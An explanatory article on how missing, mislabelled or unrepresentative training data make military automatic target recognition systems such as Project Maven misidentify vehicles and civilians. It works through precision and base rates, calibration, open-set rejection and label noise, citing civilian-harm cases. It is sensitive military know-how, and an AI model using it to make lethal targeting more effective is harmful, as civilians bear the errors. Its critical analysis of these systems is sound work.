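# How faulty training data leads military targeting systems to misidentify targets

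## How a trained system identifies a target, and what counts as a mistake

Automatic target recognition software finds and identifies military objects in data from cameras, radars and other sensors. Modern systems rely on machine learning. Engineers give a program many example pictures, and it learns from them how to tell a tank from a truck, rather than following rules the engineers wrote. How it identifies an object in a new picture therefore depends on those examples and on how closely the new picture resembles them.

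The best-known programme of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to run such software over drone video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, is a Palantir platform that now also draws on many other kinds of data. The US Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026 (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Ukraine's own system, Avengers, scans over 100,000 video streams a month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*.

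### From sensor to strike

Militaries call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists six steps: find, fix (get the object's exact coordinates and confirm its status), track, target (choose a weapon), engage and assess. Recognition software is used mainly in the first two.

Suppose a satellite photographs a road with a column of vehicles on it. One algorithm, the detector, draws a box around each thing in the picture that might matter. Another, the classifier, gives the contents of each box a name from a fixed list and a score. Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao (2023), in *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition*, divide the field into these two tasks, though many current programs do both in one pass. For satellite pictures used by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the list includes towed artillery, radars and ships, according to the Field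 Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. Once an algorithm has processed an image, the whole staff sees its detections in real time.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the clearest account of what happens after a detection. The detection appears in a yellow box on a user's screen, and human analysts are responsible for checking the label. The platform puts it on a map with other intelligence, such as radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. When a user selects the target, the platform ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen.

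In the exercises where the 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, soldiers also practised narrowing the candidates to lawful targets before prioritising them (Probasco, 2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that once a human has approved the strike, the software passes the target data and fire orders to artillery units without anyone retyping them.

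Some weapons can finish the sequence without a person. Patriot and Aegis, American air-defence systems from the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators activate that mode. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* points out that automated air defences do this only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Maven keeps a human in the loop, but how much that human adds can vary a great deal, and someone who agrees with the algorithm in quick succession effectively leaves the identification to it. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, relays one officer's description of working this way: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

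### How a neural network learns from examples

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. Sami and colleagues used vehicle pictures 68 pixels wide and 68 high, with three values per pixel, or 13,872 numbers per picture. A neural network is a long calculation that turns those numbers into a short list of scores. Their network produced ten scores that added up to one, with one score for each type of vehicle. The network's weights, which are millions of adjustable numbers, determine the scores each picture gets.

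Training sets the weights. The program takes a picture with a known label, say a T-72 tank, and runs the calculation. Suppose the network gives "T-72" a score of only 0.2. A formula called the loss turns that shortfall into a number. This experiment uses the usual formula, cross-entropy, which for a single picture is minus the natural logarithm of the score for the correct label, here −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves each weight a tiny step that way before it goes on to more pictures. After many rounds, the same tank might score 0.9, for a loss of 0.11.

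During training, the network keeps whatever pixel patterns lower the loss. No one explains to it what a turret is, so if every tank in the examples stood on sand, it can learn to identify tanks by the sand.

Developers normally hold back part of their data to test the trained system. Sami and colleagues split theirs at random, using 70% for training and the rest for validation and testing, and their classifier for infrared pictures identified 99.16% of the test vehicles correctly. This figure measures accuracy on pictures similar to the training data, because both sets showed the same ten vehicle types and came from the same collection of videos. When they adapted the classifier to visible-light pictures without using any labels for those pictures, its accuracy was 71.6%. Labelling 1% of the new pictures raised it to 80.24%.

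### Learning with and without labels

Training on labelled examples is called supervised learning. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) defines it as training in which each input comes with the correct output. Ukraine's Avengers, a military example, has a training set of 5 million annotated frames from combat missions, showing tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry groups and drones. People or software had to add each annotation.

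Unsupervised learning looks for structure in unlabelled data, such as groups, patterns and outliers. One military use is scanning satellite pictures for unusual activity. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional story built around technology in real use, mentions a kind of network called an autoencoder for this job. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a short code and then tries to rebuild the picture from the code. After training on many ordinary scenes, it rebuilds ordinary scenes well, so a scene it rebuilds badly is probably unusual. The method can detect only that a scene is unusual. In the Airwars story, the algorithms pick up unmarked trucks at a disused community centre, and an analyst later raises the idea that the trucks carry weapons.

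Self-supervised learning also uses unlabelled data but makes a task out of it, so that the data supply their own answers. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Maven includes such models. CSIS cites a former technology chief of the programme who says that they can take in thousands of detections from the picture-reading algorithms and find patterns across time. An error by the classifier can then reach the language model as though it were a fact. (The border with unsupervised learning is loose, since an autoencoder also gets its answers from its own input.)

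### Three places where data can fail

"Bad data" can mean three quite different things in a targeting system, and the remedy for one does little for the others.

Training data are the examples that set the network's weights before anyone uses it. They are missing when they contain few or no examples of a kind of object or condition that the system will meet. They are incorrect when their labels are wrong, and unrepresentative when the labels are right but the mixture, setting or look of the examples differs from what the system meets in use. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's models for Somalia were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, which is one way to make the examples resemble the battlefield. The battlefield can still change afterwards, and Colijn and Podar give the example of an army changing its uniforms.

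Sensor input is what the camera or radar records at the moment of use. Smoke, a dirty lens or a camouflage net can spoil it even if the training data are perfect. Faults in the input and in the training data often occur together. According to Probasco, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told researchers that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted, and that they then worked with the developers to improve it across different conditions. The weather had changed the input, but such a change is less likely to do harm if the training examples included similar weather. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned in 2021 that conflict hinders data collection so much that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in use as they did in testing.

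Target records are stored entries about what a place or object is, and they need not be used to train a network. Defense One (2026) describes how an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, together with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Errors in these records are typically outdated entries or clerical mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that air strike planners have recently managed their target lists mostly in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggle to keep consistent and can rarely keep current. Even a flawless classifier can't correct these errors, because it can confirm that the object at the coordinates is a large building with a flat roof, but the information about what the building is used for comes from the record.

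### What counts as a mistake

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), a legal study, distinguishes three stages at which targeting can go wrong. First, a military decides which kinds of people and objects it may lawfully attack. Then a person or program must classify each candidate as belonging to one of those kinds or not. Finally, if the attack comes later, the attacker must confirm that the person or building now in view is the one classified earlier. An error at any stage can put a civilian under fire. An error at the first stage is a legal one, which better images cannot correct. Errors at the other two are misidentification, which means giving an object, place or person the wrong identity.

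NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is an example of the last kind. The attackers mistook the embassy for a different building, and nobody had judged the embassy itself a lawful target.

A 2019 strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how software can detect an object correctly and the target can still be misidentified. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, when Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and, according to Shabibi, never released the results of a second review. Maven was right that there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was identifying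 it as an enemy vehicle, and the published account does not attribute that step to the software.

People made such errors long before Maven. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a work on responsibility in human-machine teams, describes a Center for Naval Analyses study of more than 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm. The study divided them into misidentification and collateral damage (harm to civilians from an attack on something else) and proposed several uses of AI to reduce both. Maven played no part in the drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, and one member of the Maven team has argued that its software would have saved them. The useful questions about a system are therefore how often it errs and in which direction.

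### Precision, recall and the base rate

A false positive occurs when the system flags something that is not a target, and a false negative occurs when it fails to flag a real target. Precision measures the share of flagged objects that are targets, and recall measures the share of real targets that the system flags.

A system can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse, and public claims often give only one of the two. The Ukrainian ministry's statement that Avengers identifies 70% of enemy military equipment is a recall figure. It doesn't show how many tractors the system also flags as military equipment. Kraus reports that more than half of the detections in Maven's early work in Somalia were wrong, which puts precision below 50%, even though an algorithm once picked out a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

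Precision depends heavily on how rare targets are. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 vehicles on a road are military, and a system flags 90% of the military vehicles and 5% of the civilian ones. It flags 90 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones (5% of 9,900), so its precision is 90 divided by 585, or about 15%.

Now test the same system, with the same two error rates, on a set of 10,000 pictures of which half show military vehicles.

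| | Road, 1% military | Test set, 50% military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 4,500 |
| Military vehicles missed | 10 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 495 | 250 |
| Civilian vehicles left alone | 9,405 | 4,750 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 15.4% | 94.7% |

Nothing about the software has changed between the columns. In general, if *b* is the share of vehicles that are military (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the share of civilian vehicles that the system wrongly flags, then

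precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is 1%, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is tiny. Raising precision on the road to 50% would require cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9%. Raising it to 90% would require a rate of about 0.1%, or one civilian vehicle wrongly flagged in every thousand.

Real test sets can resemble a real road even less than the half-and-half one does. In the collection that Sami and colleagues used, only two of the ten classes were civilian, a pickup and a sport vehicle. If the classes were equal in size, the imaginary system above would score a precision of almost 99% on it. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading for a different reason. On the road the system is right about 95% of the time, but a system that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

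Operators can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the system flags an object. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 1%. The system then flags 70 military and 99 civilian vehicles, so precision rises to 41%, but it misses 20 more military vehicles than before. Wolf makes the same point in legal terms, arguing that stricter standards to protect civilians may mean missing more real targets. Setting the threshold means deciding how many of one error to accept for fewer of the other, and more data will not settle that decision.

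A second check between a flag and a strike can remove many of the civilian vehicles. Suppose an analyst or another sensor passes 90% of the military vehicles among the flags and only 5% of the civilian ones. That leaves 81 military and about 25 civilian vehicles, which raises precision to about 77%. The arithmetic holds only if the second check does not tend to fail on the same vehicles as the first. Two cameras looking at the same tarpaulin-covered truck may both misidentify it, and a tired analyst may click "accept" without properly checking the flag. Time for checking may also be short. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand targeting decisions an hour, and the 18th Airborne Corps has run its targeting cell with roughly 20 people, according to Probasco. If 20 people shared a thousand decisions an hour evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention.

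## Missing data: objects the system was never shown

A false positive rate is an average, so it can be low even when a system gets one kind of vehicle wrong almost every time. Suppose 50 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles on the imaginary road are combine harvesters, the training data contained no harvesters, and the system flags all 50 as tanks. Those errors add only about half a percentage point to its false positive rate. Every harvester driver is in danger, but a test set without harvesters would not reveal the problem.

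### What military collections lack

An army can photograph its own vehicles at any time, but to photograph a foreign one from every side it has to buy, borrow or capture it. MSTAR, the public collection that radar researchers have used most since the late 1990s, covers only ten vehicle types, nine Soviet designs and an American bulldozer. Its images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds up a picture of the ground as the aircraft or satellite carrying it moves, and which works at night and through cloud. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a much larger collection, points out that MSTAR can't show that the recognition problem is solved, because it was collected under ideal conditions. The newer collection has 40 vehicle types, but all are civilian.

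One vehicle also needs a great many pictures. Covering it every 5 degrees from four heights takes 288, and repeating this for eight turret positions takes 2,304. Radar needs this variety more than a camera does, because a small change of angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, as *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains. The paper adds that measured radar data cost considerably more than ordinary photographs and usually take an expert to label. A system can have trouble even with a second vehicle of a type it has been shown. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017), a basic network correctly named 90.5% of MSTAR test pictures when the training data included that individual vehicle, and 84.1% when they did not.

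Civilian datasets are easier to get, but they lack the military's categories. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested public models on a military detection task and merged tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into one "vehicle" class so that models trained on civilian data could be included. Such a model may detect a tank, but it can't distinguish it from a bus.

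A collection may include rare objects but have too few examples of them to matter during training. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues, 2026) used a collection with 5,303 radar pictures of cargo ships, 1,825 of fishing vessels and 139 of tankers. Tankers make up less than 2% of it, so never predicting "tanker" raises a network's loss very little. One of the six models tested had an overall accuracy of 73.1%, almost exactly the share of cargo ships. Its accuracy averaged over the three types was 36%, compared with 33% for predicting "cargo" every time.

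Unusual views are missing because aircraft tend to collect from a few convenient heights. Radar engineers describe the view by its depression angle, the angle at which the radar looks down from the horizontal. A vehicle 3 metres high casts a radar shadow about 11 metres long at 15° and less than 2 metres long at 60°, so the same truck makes two very different pictures. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured what this costs, using the 40 civilian types and always 230 pictures per type. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% on new pictures from that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15° away, accuracy averaged 57%, and it fell to 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. (A change of viewing angle also defeated an experimental US Air Force missile detector.)

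Training data can also lack civilian objects, even though tractors, water trucks and ambulances are common and mostly easy to photograph in peacetime. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that some data are too dangerous or expensive to collect, which surely includes images of an ambulance working under fire. Much of the gap probably comes from what collectors look for, and where. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, imagine software for identifying protected buildings whose developers assumed that Western architecture, such as that of churches, was typical of civilian objects everywhere. Such software could easily miss a place of worship built in another style.

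### Protected emblems and water containers

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, published by Just Security in April 2026, argues that the US military's tests of targeting software leave these emblems out. According to the article, the Defense Department does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. The article also claims that the emblems "appear to be absent" from training sets, because most battlefield data show combat and lawful targets. This claim is weaker than the one about testing, because the article does not identify any training set that someone has checked.

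The worry is still reasonable, because aid work can look military. Aid workers travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, keep supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk regularly with armed groups. If the training data contain military convoys but no aid convoys, nothing in training teaches the network to tell the two apart. Just Security calls for pass-or-fail tests that the software fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present.

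Such a test would be easier to pass with some sensors than others. In a satellite photograph with 30-centimetre pixels, a one-metre cross on a roof is about three pixels wide. A radar image records shape and material, so a painted cross barely shows up. According to the article, enemies may also misuse the emblems, but this would not remove the duty to protect civilians.

The article opens with four attacks. The first is the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which hit an aid worker's car after the US military mistook the water jugs he had loaded into it for explosives. In November 2023, an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters in southern Lebanon after the family had loaded water into a car. The article suggests that software trained on footage of car bombs may have picked out both cars. The mechanism is plausible because a network can learn to treat loading containers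 as a sign of a bomb if its training data show people doing so before bombings but never show families loading water. But the article says it is "impossible to know" how the targets were selected, and in the Lebanese case it isn't established that anyone mistook the water for explosives.

The article makes no claim about AI in the third attack, on a marked World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza in 2024. It describes AI's contribution to the fourth, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, as unclear. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an internal US inquiry reportedly blamed that strike on outdated data and human error. So none of the four is a known case of software misidentifying a civilian object. The argument about testing doesn't depend on them, because it concerns what the Pentagon requires before it uses a system.

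Outsiders may never be able to settle such cases. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) reports that when the US department was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Lawfare attributes mistaken strikes to a deeply flawed process for selecting targets rather than to AI. That may be right about past strikes, but a flawed process is also less likely to catch a classifier's mistakes.

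### Why a fixed list forces an answer

Take a classifier whose list has only three entries: tank, truck and gun. It receives a picture of a combine harvester, a big, boxy machine with a long unloading pipe that can look like a barrel. The network's last step before its answer produces a raw score for each entry, and here the scores are 4 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for gun. A formula called softmax then turns them into percentages. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give it in its usual form, where *z*ₖ is the raw score of entry *k* and the sum runs over the whole list:

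*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The exponentials of 4, 1 and 0 are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by the total gives about 94% for tank, 5% for truck and 2% for gun (these add up to 101% because of rounding). The unrounded percentages for the entries on the list always add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "something else".

Softmax also ignores how high or low the raw scores are overall and uses only the differences between them, so scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same 94%, 5% and 2%. Low scores for every category could mean that the object resembles nothing on the list, but the percentages would not show it.

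A second problem is that training teaches a classifier the boundaries between known types but not where each type ends, as Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) explain in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, a study with co-authors from the US Army Research Laboratory. Suppose a network separated tanks from trucks by width alone, with the boundary at 3 metres, and the tank score gained 5 points on the truck score for every extra metre. For a tank 3.6 metres wide, the tank score would be 3 points ahead, which softmax turns into a 95% probability of "tank". For a harvester with a 6-metre cutting head, it would be 15 points ahead, giving a probability above 99.999%, higher than for any real tank.

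Adding an "other" entry to the list helps with the kinds of objects developers put into it. If they include harvesters, the system may still encounter a drilling rig. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) cites the range of possible unknown objects as a reason why rejecting them is hard. The detector can't be relied on to filter out such objects before they reach the classifier. It may ignore some of them, but a detector designed to find vehicles in general will correctly draw a box around a harvester.

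Shaya's experiment on gaps in a collection shows forced answers on real radar pictures. Shaya trained networks on pictures taken at two depression angles and tested them at one of those angles. The training data included pictures at the test angle for 30 of the 40 vehicle types, but only pictures at the other angle for the remaining ten. Shaya rotated the types so that each one lacked training pictures at the test angle once, and compared the results with those of networks that had no pictures of any type at that angle.

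| Gap between the two angles | Accuracy on a type when no type has pictures at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 have them | Share of missing-type pictures given the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Filling most of the gaps in the data made recognition worse for the types that were still missing. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to treat the look of the test angle as a sign that an object was one of the 30 types, because only those types were shown at that angle in training. At the largest gap, the networks chose one of the 30 types 89.5% of the time, compared with about 75% for random guessing. They named the 30 types themselves correctly in 69–86% of cases, so an operator would have had little reason for suspicion. Shaya describes the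 wrong answers as confident, but the published results cover only the names the networks chose, not the scores attached to them.

### Confidence and calibration

Operators can ignore answers with low confidence scores, but this catches such errors reliably only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct.

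The usual measure of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts *n* answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*. Suppose a system names 100 vehicles. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, but only 48 of those answers, or 80%, are right. On the other 40 its confidence averages 65% and 24 answers, or 60%, are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

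Guo and colleagues found that in most of the networks they tested, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 4–10 percentage points, typically because the networks were too confident. Training may cause this because a network that already names nearly every training picture correctly can still lower its loss by becoming surer of the same answers. For example, raising the score for a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss on that picture from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the answer doesn't change.

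An expected calibration error (ECE) applies only to the kind of pictures used to calculate it. Suppose a system labels 100 vehicles as tanks with 94% confidence, and 94 of them are tanks. Its ECE is zero. If it then labels 50 harvesters as tanks, also with 94% confidence, only 94 of its 150 answers are right, or 63%, and its ECE rises to 31%.

The most popular correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature *T*, before softmax. With *T* = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the percentages become 74%, 16% and 10%. The order never changes, so the network still labels the harvester a tank, but with less confidence. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures that the network did not train on. The method works well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%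 for one network that named everyday objects, and from 4.3% to 2.4% for one that told 196 kinds of car apart.

They also stated that those results depend on the training, tuning and test pictures all coming from the same distribution. If the pictures come from different distributions, two problems arise. A real tank and a harvester with the same raw scores get the same confidence at any temperature, so no choice of *T* can separate them. A temperature that suits clear pictures of known vehicles may also be far too low for other pictures, because errors on those pictures were not used to set it.

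For a long time, most researchers tested new calibration methods only on data that matched the tuning data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite and aerial images on mismatched data, by setting the temperature on clean pictures and then adding cloud. For one group of models at a middling level of cloud, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections of this type helped under mild changes in the data, helped less as the changes grew, and could leave a model worse calibrated than before when the changes were severe.

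*Beyond Accuracy* also reports that replacing the models' final layer with one that estimates its own uncertainty roughly halved their overconfidence under heavy cloud. On clean pictures, however, the change tripled the calibration error, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

Small military collections can also make a network overconfident. If the network makes no mistakes on the tuning pictures, the calculation pushes the temperature *T* towards zero and the confidence towards 100%. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen simply because the tuning set is too small, and suggest forbidding any temperature that would raise the network's confidence.

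### Letting the system answer "unknown"

Open-set recognition is the task of correctly naming objects of known types while rejecting objects of unknown types. Out-of-distribution detection is the broader task of spotting any input unlike those the system was built for, including a familiar tank in an unfamiliar snowstorm. Hodge and colleagues, who also count anomaly detection as part of this broader task, give two examples from traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside what the designers of a car for European roads planned for, while a rare European sign is within their plans, but the system may not have learned it from the few pictures available. Similarly, a weapon nobody had heard of would be outside a targeting system's design, while a known but scarce weapon might be included in the design but have too few pictures for the system to learn it.

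The simplest method rejects any answer whose softmax confidence falls below a threshold, but it can fail when an unknown object scores high, as the harvester did at 94%. OpenMax, an older alternative, measures how far the network's internal numbers, taken one step before the raw scores, lie from those of typical training pictures. It then uses extreme value statistics to estimate the probability that the object is unknown. A simpler version averages the internal numbers for each known type and rejects any object too far from all the averages. If nearly all training tanks lie within 3 units of the tank average and the harvester lies 9 units away, the system can reject it even though "tank" is its best match.

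Safaei and colleagues added a yes-or-no classifier for each known type. The main classifier picks the closest known type, and that type's yes-or-no classifier then has to confirm the choice. They tested this on visible-light and thermal pictures of eight vehicle types, six military and two civilian, using five types picked at random as known and three as unknown. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a random unknown object gets a higher "unknown" score than a random known one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

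Plain softmax confidence did better in this test than one might expect from the harvester example, with an AUROC of 96% for visible-light pictures taken at 1,000 metres. The AUROC fell to 90% at 3,000 metres and to 86% for thermal pictures. When the system had to either name the vehicle or answer "unknown", softmax was right on 81% of visible-light pictures from all distances, and the new method on 86%. The test was fairly easy because the unknown vehicles came from the same collection as the known ones. The yes-or-no classifiers learn what is not a tank only from the other known types, so, like the main classifier, they have never been shown a harvester.

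Recent results on ships are much less encouraging. Awais and colleagues removed one ship type at a time from the training data, then measured how well several scores detected the missing type. The table gives the AUROC for two of these scores, softmax confidence and distance from the nearest type average.

| Collection and unknown type | Softmax confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 62.9% | 59.6% |
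| FUSARShip, fishing | 42.1% | 66.3% |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 42.5% | 87.9% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 45.8% | 57.9% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58.4% | 48.0% |

A figure below 50% means that the unknown ships tended to get higher confidence than the known ones. This happened with fishing vessels in FUSARShip, even though a network trained without them classified about 98% of the known ships correctly. Distance did better in four of the six tests, but for tankers in OpenSARShip it was no better than guessing. Another common method, which switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes, stayed close to 50% throughout. These figures also overstate performance in practice, because each one comes from whichever of six models did best, and an operator who doesn't know what the unknown object will be can't choose the model that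 way.

*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) found that methods that classified known vehicle types more accurately were also better at rejecting unknown ones, in a test on MSTAR with seven known types and three unknown. Awais and colleagues found no such link in their test on ships. The two findings may be compatible, because the MSTAR test compared different methods on the same unknown vehicles, while the ship test changed which ships were unknown. A better method may well help with a given unknown type, but high accuracy on known types does little to predict which unknown types the system will misidentify as known, because that depends on how closely they resemble the known types.

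Shaya proposes a way to handle gaps in viewing angle without a new network. The radar's angle is always recorded, so software can compare it with the angles in the training data for each candidate type and send the picture to an analyst when the difference is large. The rule can't help with a vehicle whose type isn't among the candidates.

### What refusing costs

Every method for labeling an object "unknown" needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold also rejects objects that the system would have named correctly. If a system sees 900 vehicles of known types and 100 of unknown types, a stricter threshold rejects more of the 100 but also some of the 900 that the system would have named correctly.

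| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known types named correctly | 850 | 690 |
| Known types named wrongly | 30 | 10 |
| Unknown types given a known name | 60 | 20 |
| Answered "unknown" | 60 | 280 |

The strict threshold prevents 60 wrong names but also loses 160 correct ones. It leaves 280 vehicles for people to examine, which would take one analyst 5.6 hours at the 72 seconds per decision calculated earlier for a busy targeting cell. The lenient threshold would leave 1.2 hours of work.

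Researchers therefore report both sides of the trade-off. *SmoothOperator* (2026) measures the share of known objects that a system both accepts and names correctly when it wrongly accepts 5% of the unknown ones. It also reports an average over all thresholds. In the example, the strict threshold still accepts 20% of the unknown vehicles, so meeting the 5% standard would mean rejecting even more known ones. *ELC* (2026), a paper on identifying radar pulses, compares the share of inputs that a system answers with its recall on those answers, so that a user can fix one and find the best available value of the other.

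*An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes a civilian classifier that can leave a vehicle unlabelled when its confidence is low. On 311 pictures from a new source, the share of minivans it left unlabelled rose from 2.4% to 25%. Its F1 score for minivans, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.91 to 0.72, almost entirely because of these missing labels rather than wrong ones. For a targeting system, leaving an object unlabelled is much better than mislabelling it, as long as someone has time to check the unlabelled objects.

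When the system refuses to classify an object, operators still have to decide what to do about it. An unknown object may be a harvester or a new enemy rocket launcher. If operators leave unknown objects alone, the launcher gets away, but treating them as suspicious puts the harvester driver back in danger.

These remedies do almost nothing to help a system recognise protected emblems. A truck with a red cross on its side looks much like other trucks, so a system can correctly classify it as a truck with high confidence instead of returning "unknown". For the system to take the cross into account, developers have to include labelled pictures of emblems in the training data and test separately whether the system recognises them.

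## Incorrect data: wrong labels in training and test sets

Adding pictures of ambulances and red crosses to the training data helps only if the pictures are labelled correctly. If an annotator has labelled an ambulance "military truck", training pushes the network towards classifying it as one.

People do much of this labelling by hand. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven in 2022, sought bids in 2024 for its largest labelling contract so far, worth up to $708 million. Maven's image-analysis algorithms rely heavily on such labels, according to NGA (2024). The agency's director at the time called telling combatants from non-combatants "one of the hardest things we do in targeting" (Breaking Defense, *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push*, 2024). Annotators face the same difficulty, often with only the image to judge from.

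### How labels go wrong

People confuse things that look alike, and they don't always give the same picture the same label twice. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator sorted outdoor pictures into classes such as "clear", "cloudy" and "obscured". Three months later the same person relabelled 232 of them and changed 54% of the exact labels, mostly to a neighbouring class. An annotator could confuse two similar tanks in the same way. Radar pictures are even harder to label because they don't look like the objects they show. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, consider some wrong labels unavoidable in such data.

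Annotators often have to guess what overhead images show. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) describes satellite images of a flood in which annotators left cloud-covered areas unmarked, although there was water under the cloud. Annotators can also name an object correctly but draw its box in the wrong place. If a truck is 12 pixels long, a box shifted 4 pixels along its length cuts off a third of the truck and includes road instead.

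Some labels come from outside the picture. If an intelligence report lists a compound as a military depot, an annotator may label every truck parked there as military, and one mistaken or out-of-date report then produces hundreds of wrong labels that all agree. (Labels for people, such as "combatant", can depend entirely on information of this kind, and people may dispute the criteria as well.)

Automatic labelling saves money but passes on the mistakes of whatever rule or model does it. Having a person check each suggested label only partly guards against this. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels annotators gave with and without a suggested answer. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the average share of annotators choosing that answer by 16.8 percentage points, but in one collection of street scenes it had no such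 effect.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Whether wrong labels mislead a network depends on where they fall. For a picture *x* with true label *y* and recorded label *ỹ*, the probability that the recorded label is *j* is

P(*ỹ* = *j* | *x*) = Σᵢ P(*y* = *i* | *x*) × P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*, *x*).

The sum runs over every true label *i* the picture could have. Each term multiplies the probability of that label by the chance that an annotator records it as *j*. With enough data, cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's score for each label *j* equals this sum, so the network learns to predict the labels annotators would record.

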